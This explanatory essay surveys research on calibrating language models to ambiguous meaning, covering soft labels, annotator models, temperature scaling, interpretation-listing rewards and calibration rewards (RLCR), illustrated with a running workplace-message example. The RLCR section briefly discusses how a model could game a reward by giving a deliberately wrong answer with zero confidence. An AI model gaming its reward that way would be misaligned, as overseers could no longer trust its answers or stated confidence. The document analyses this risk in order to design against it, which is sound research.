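In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of training on bullying comments from Instagram. Five annotators had rated how severe each comment was, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments in the main test. The researchers trained two copies of a small language model to rate a comment as mild, moderate or severe after reading the five comments before it. One copy learned from majority labels and the other from the share of annotators who chose each rating.

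The two copies picked the majority label almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.685 and 0.696. But their Brier scores (lower is better), measured against the annotators' shares, were 0.294 for the copy trained on majority labels and 0.155 for the other. A developer who checked only the F1 scores would have missed most of the difference.

Much of the improvement came from making the model less certain. Another copy was trained without information about how the annotators had split. Its training target took the majority label and moved some of the probability to neighboring levels of severity by a fixed rule. It scored 0.167, achieving about nine-tenths of the improvement. Training on distributions can also make a model too uncertain. The models did worst on comments where all five annotators agreed, because they rarely put nearly all the probability on one answer. Such a model might give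 Ana a cautious answer even if Ben had called her lazy and useless.

When labels form a scale, the penalty should also reflect how far off a prediction is. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came second in the competition to predict annotators' disagreement. In one experiment, the team trained RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, to match the spread of observers' sarcasm ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. Its predicted ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the real ones, compared with 1.17 points for always predicting the most common rating.

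The method worked less well on paraphrases, for which the team had only 400 training examples, each with four ratings on an 11-point scale. RoBERTa's error was 1.56 points, while GPT-4o's was 1.12 when it was given examples of each annotator's ratings and explanations. Four ratings on an 11-point scale are a poor guide to how a larger group would answer, so a model that matches them closely is partly learning noise.

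### Predicting each reader and adding up

A system can instead predict what each reader would say and calculate the share from those predictions. Xu and Jurgens describe several designs. One gives each annotator a separate output on top of a shared model. Another represents each annotator by a list of numbers learned from their labels, which works better with thousands of annotators who have each labeled only a few texts. Either way, the predicted share for N readers is

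share = (1/N) × Σ p(reader j sees a dig).

A model can be trained to predict how each reader would interpret a message. If five of Ben's readers would each see a dig with probability 0.9 and the other five with probability 0.3, the predicted share who see one is 0.6. Unlike a model trained on shares, this model also shows that there are two camps. A developer can choose to count only people on Ben's team. Bisharat and colleagues describe a version called jury learning, in which the designer chooses whose votes the system follows.

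Older models assume that each text has one hidden correct label and that annotators differ in how often they get it wrong. This assumption seems better suited to what Ben intended than to how his message comes across. But these models infer the hidden label from the annotators' votes, so they can treat a shared mistake as the truth and rate the one annotator who got it right as less reliable.

For their competition entry, Ignatev and colleagues used GPT-4o to predict the spread of annotators' labels, without training a model. They showed it ten texts that one annotator had labeled, along with the labels, and asked it to predict that person's label for a new text. They repeated this for every annotator and counted the predicted labels. On sarcasm, the error in the predicted spread was 0.79 points, about the same as for RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on label distributions.

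The choice of the ten examples mattered a little. For sarcasm, examples that reflected how often the person used each rating worked better than texts similar to the new one (0.79 against 0.84). For irony, where the only answers were yes and no, similar texts worked slightly better.

The models often predicted agreement on texts that looked straightforward but had divided people. In one case, someone reminisces about old Indian coins, and another user replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found the reply ironic, though nothing in the post clearly suggests irony. A model could make the same error with Ben's message, since "Great, thanks" looks like ordinary gratitude.

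It may take many examples to learn how one person interprets text. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who had labeled pairs of sentences and explained their choices. A classifier given a single label and explanation identified the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it averaged 50 annotations from the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

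The same researchers trained models to imitate one annotator at a time. They first fine-tuned a model on that person's labels and explanations, then trained it to prefer the person's answers over a colleague's answers to the same questions. This second step made the imitations easier to recognize than fine-tuning alone did, and both methods beat putting 50 examples in a prompt. Each dataset had only four annotators, which is too few to show how well this works for a wider population.

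An adviser that had seen dozens of Ana's reactions might predict well how she would take a message. That would help Ben if he asked about a draft, but it wouldn't show Ana whether he had meant his message as a dig.

### Adjusting a finished model

A developer who already has a model can correct its probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the scores behind the probabilities by one number, T. For a yes-or-no question, the new probability q satisfies

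log(q / (1 − q)) = (1/T) × log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the old probability. With T = 2, 95% becomes 81% and 60% becomes 55%. The developer chooses the T that makes the probabilities fit a set of labeled messages best.

Bisharat and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of training on distributions could come from an adjustment like this. They estimated that even a perfect model would score 0.069 rather than zero, because five annotators are only a sample of the people who could have rated a comment. The last column below shows how far each method moved the original model from its score of 0.294 towards 0.069. The percentage in the third row is calculated from the published scores.

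| Method | Brier score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| The same model with temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| Training on annotators' shares, with no adjustment | 0.155 | 62% |
| Training on majority labels, then a 12-number adjustment | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on annotators' shares, then the same adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |

The 12-number adjustment recalculates each of the three severity scores from all three, using nine weights and three constants. Adding it to the ordinary model worked better than retraining on the annotators' shares without the adjustment. Fitting it to one annotator's label per comment worked as well as fitting it to all five, because the same 12 numbers apply to every comment. A platform that has collected only one label per post could therefore still use it.

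The results were more mixed on two other datasets. On a dataset of irony, temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap and the richer adjustment added nothing. On a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, temperature scaling closed 27% and the richer adjustment only 22%. Training on distributions as well raised the totals to 67% for irony and 32% for abuse. Both adjustments take little effort, so they are a sensible first step, but a developer has to test which one suits the data.

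An adjustment corrects how confident the model is on average, but it can't add information the model lacks. After the 12-number adjustment, the model was still no better than chance at picking out the comments that annotators disagreed about. If a model gives the same score to Ben's message and to a much nastier one, temperature scaling will also give them the same new score.

### Rewarding several interpretations

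These methods assign probabilities to labels chosen in advance, but a private adviser usually has to generate the possible interpretations itself. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list up to five interpretations of a question, each with its own answer.

For example, a user might ask a film database to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget." The budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each interpretation requires a different database query. The model reads the request and a description of the database, reasons about what the user could mean, and writes each interpretation with its query. Software then runs the queries and compares their results with those of the accepted queries.

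The reward depends on how many answers the annotators accepted:

- If they accepted several, the reward is recall, the share of the accepted answers that the model found.
- If they accepted only one, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that were right.

In the film example, a model that gives only one of the two valid queries gets a reward of 0.5, and one that gives both gets 1. If a request has only one valid query and the model adds a second, wrong one, its reward drops from 1 to 0.5. Training requires only the accepted answers, not written interpretations, and these answers already exist wherever annotators answered the same question differently.

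Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. They trained Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, separately on two datasets. Ambrosia's training set contains 1,026 ambiguous database requests and 2,380 clear ones. Abg-CoQA contains 741 ambiguous questions about a passage of text and 5,727 clear ones. They repeated the ambiguous examples until these outnumbered the clear ones three to one. They also tested the Ambrosia-trained model on AmbiQT, a set of database requests it had never seen.

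The table shows how often each system found every accepted answer to an ambiguous question.

| System | Ambrosia | Abg-CoQA | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted to list interpretations | 3.8% | 45.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, with the same prompt | 18.3% | 45.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned to copy example answers | 58.8% | 20.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with the rewards | 74.1% | 61.0% | 49.1% |

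The small model trained with rewards beat a model almost 60 times its size that was only prompted. It also did much better on unfamiliar databases than the fine-tuned model, which seems to have learned patterns specific to one dataset. In a separate check, people judged that about nine in ten of its interpretations fitted their accompanying answers.

The model often treated clear requests as ambiguous. Only 41% of its answers to clear questions about passages were right, about the same as before training, because it kept adding alternative interpretations. It did better on clear database requests (75%). Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, offering too many interpretations is better than silently choosing the wrong one. But extra interpretations could harm Ana, because an adviser with this habit might invent a friendly reading of a plain insult.

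The reward also does not depend on how likely each interpretation is. An adviser trained this way could tell Ana that Ben meant either blame or relief, but it would give the same list whether the chance of blame was 5% or 95%.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as real knowledge, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and its confidence q, and the reward is

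c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score for that answer. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. With 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

A model does best under this penalty by reporting its true probability. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for stating q is

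p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero exactly when q = p.

The model might still try to avoid the penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The c in the reward prevents this. A model that states its true probability receives p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would get about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0.

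Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require information from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Training with RLCR instead of the ordinary reward lowered the model's expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and its accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%.

The result was much weaker on six sets of questions the model hadn't trained on. RLCR reduced calibration error there from 0.46 to 0.21, which still leaves a typical gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

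*SanSi* (2026) uses a similar reward for choosing among fixed options. The reward is the usual 1 or 0 minus the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, which on average also pushes the model towards the best Brier score. In three training runs, calibration errors were 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training. Accuracy was about the same. So when the options are fixed, reinforcement learning seems to add only a little.

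Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, combined the two kinds of reward. Their model gives three answers in one response, each with its own confidence. Its reward is one point for each right answer, minus the average squared error of the three confidences. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, adding the penalty for confidence errors reduced the calibration error for the set of three from 0.13 to 0.02. But the first diagnosis was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for a model trained with RLCR to give only one.

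The method failed on the questions with missing paragraphs. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of its sets of answers contained the right one. The calibration error for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. An adviser with this tendency might tell Ana there is a 60% chance that Ben was expressing blame and a 40% chance that he was expressing relief, leaving no chance that he was joking about something else or hadn't decided what he meant. The developer could add a "none of these" option and check that the model uses it often enough.

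### The labels decide what the probability is about

The proof guarantees only that the model will do best by predicting the labels it is trained on. Suppose a developer collects 100 messages like Ben's, each of which splits readers six to four, and the model can't usefully tell them apart.

| Label for each message | Messages labeled "dig" | Model's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| The majority vote | 100 | 100% |
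| The vote of one reader, chosen at random | 60 | 60% |
| The writer's own answer, if half admit a dig | 50 | 50% |

All three models could be perfectly calibrated, and their outputs might all be called "the probability that this message is a dig," but only the last model is trained to predict what Ben would say he meant.

A writer's own report may not match what he meant. If 60 of 100 writers intended a dig but ten of those 60 deny it, the model will learn to answer 50%. A test against the same labels will show perfect calibration because it contains the same ten false denials. No reward can fix this, so developers need to ask writers in a way that gives them little reason to lie.

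A model can learn more than one of these probabilities if developers ask it a separate question for each and train its answers on labels for that question. It could then estimate for a moderator that there is about a 50% chance Ben intended a dig and that about 60% of readers would see one.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models reason at length before they answer. This reasoning could help by bringing up the supplier as an explanation, or it could make the model too confident in one interpretation.

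*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight reasoning models on ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human votes on each item, and compared the probabilities each model gave before and after its reasoning. On two of the dataset's three parts, all seven models picked the majority answer more often after reasoning. On the third, five of the seven picked it less often. The models' probabilities moved closer to the human votes in 19 of the 21 comparisons.

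The researchers then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. Models that read the same reasoning nearly always reached the same accuracy. On one part of the dataset, the choice of reasoning text accounted for more than 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in how close the probabilities were to the human votes. Which model read the text accounted for 83% of the variation in that closeness. Chen and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is good for settling on a top answer but poor for spreading probability over the alternatives.

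These percentages describe what makes the results differ, not how much reasoning helps. Reasoning can bring every model somewhat closer to the human votes without changing the differences between models, which is roughly what happened. The experiment is therefore a reason not to rely on longer reasoning to fix a model's probabilities, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes them worse.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In the RLCR experiments, the model answered and then wrote an analysis of how sure it should be. Without the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking a model trained with the ordinary reward for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Reasoning about doubt seems to help mainly when training also rewards the model for good calibration.

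### Where a well-trained model can still mislead

An average can hide the readings of a minority. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined repeated human ratings and found that they often form separate clusters. If five people rate the hostility of Ben's message as 1 out of 5 and five rate it as 5, the average is 3, which nobody gave. A model that predicts the full distribution of ratings avoids this problem but doesn't show who is in each cluster.

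Bisharat and colleagues found such a hidden split in the irony dataset. Men and women called nearly the same share of texts ironic (32% and 30%), yet the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed about 26% of the texts. Training on the combined distribution improved the fit to both groups, but the model still fit women's judgments less well than men's, by the same amount as before. A single distribution for each text can't match two groups that read it differently, but annotator models can if the data records who gave each label. Xu and Jurgens warn that models trained on few labels from a group may reproduce stereotypes about it.

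Calibration can also fail when a model moves to a new community. Suppose it learned from workplaces where half the people who write messages like Ben's admit they meant a dig. At a company where only 10% do, it will keep estimating 50%, and nothing in the message will reveal the mistake. The employer could collect some local labels and refit the adjustment. Labels for readers' opinions are easy to collect, since one per message may be enough, but for intentions the employer has to ask the writers.

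Finally, a model may have a good internal estimate of how likely each meaning is, but its response may not reflect that estimate. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) compared messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. The final message is identical whether the sender wants recognition or blunt criticism, and only an earlier sentence reveals which. The researchers looked for the difference in intention in the model's internal activity. According to the paper's subtitle, models represent such intentions "more reliably than they act on" them.

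Temperature scaling corrects probabilities that Ana never sees. The chatbot may internally assign a 60% probability that the speaker meant a dig and still write her a reply in which every sentence assumes it. RLCR comes closer to solving this problem because it trains the confidence that the model writes down. But it rewards one number at the end of an answer, and Ana's impression will depend on the whole reply.

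### The dataset that is missing

None of these training methods has been properly tested on real disputes about what someone meant. RLCR and its successors used questions with known answers, and the work on distributions used readers' opinions.

New tests of how well models understand indirect language often take their correct answers from annotators, so when annotators disagree, the tests can't show which of them understood the speaker. In one item from *CEI* (2026), a sibling who has lately been canceling plans announces right before dinner that they need to go out with friends. Three annotators each gave a different answer about what the sibling was feeling. All three agreed on only 14% of the test's scenarios.

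Some datasets use labels from the people who wrote the text. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes a sarcasm dataset in which people labeled their own tweets and rewrote the sarcastic ones literally. According to the survey, such labels are more reliable but make datasets smaller. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus is fairly large and includes the speakers' own ratings, but its conversations are imaginary, so no speaker was trying to win a real argument.

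Researchers could build a better dataset by asking people what they meant before anyone has complained. They could recruit workplaces and online communities whose members agree to take part, and occasionally ask someone about a message they had just posted. Ben would answer before he knew that Ana was upset, when he had much less reason to deny a dig. His answer would be confidential, and he could choose "thanks," "a dig," "both" or "I hadn't decided."

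The researchers would then wait to see which messages led to a dispute. For each of those, and for a sample of the others, they would record:

- the thread, and any relevant facts that only some people knew, such as the supplier's delay
- what the recipient took the message to mean, before hearing the writer's explanation
- the writer's later explanation, to see how often it differs from the first answer
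- the readings of at least 20 members of the same community, with some seeing only the message and others the whole thread
- an anonymous code for each reader, so that minority readings stay visible.

Collecting enough disputes would be expensive. If one message in 200 led to a dispute, researchers would have to question writers about 400,000 messages to get 2,000 disputes. If they focused on messages with wording like "finally", and one in 20 of those led to a dispute, they would need 40,000 messages. They would have to record how they chose the messages, because a model trained mostly on such wording would otherwise overestimate how common digs are.

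The test would also need to be large. Researchers would need about 320 messages that the model rates as 70% likely to be digs to check whether between 65% and 75% of them really are. They should also leave some of the communities out of training entirely, so that the test measures how well the model does among people it hasn't learned from.

Such a dataset would still have flaws. People who agree to take part may be more careful with their words, and some will deceive the researchers or themselves even in a confidential answer. But developers could use it to train a model to estimate separate probabilities for what Ben meant, how Ana took it and how their colleagues read it, then check each estimate against what those people reported.
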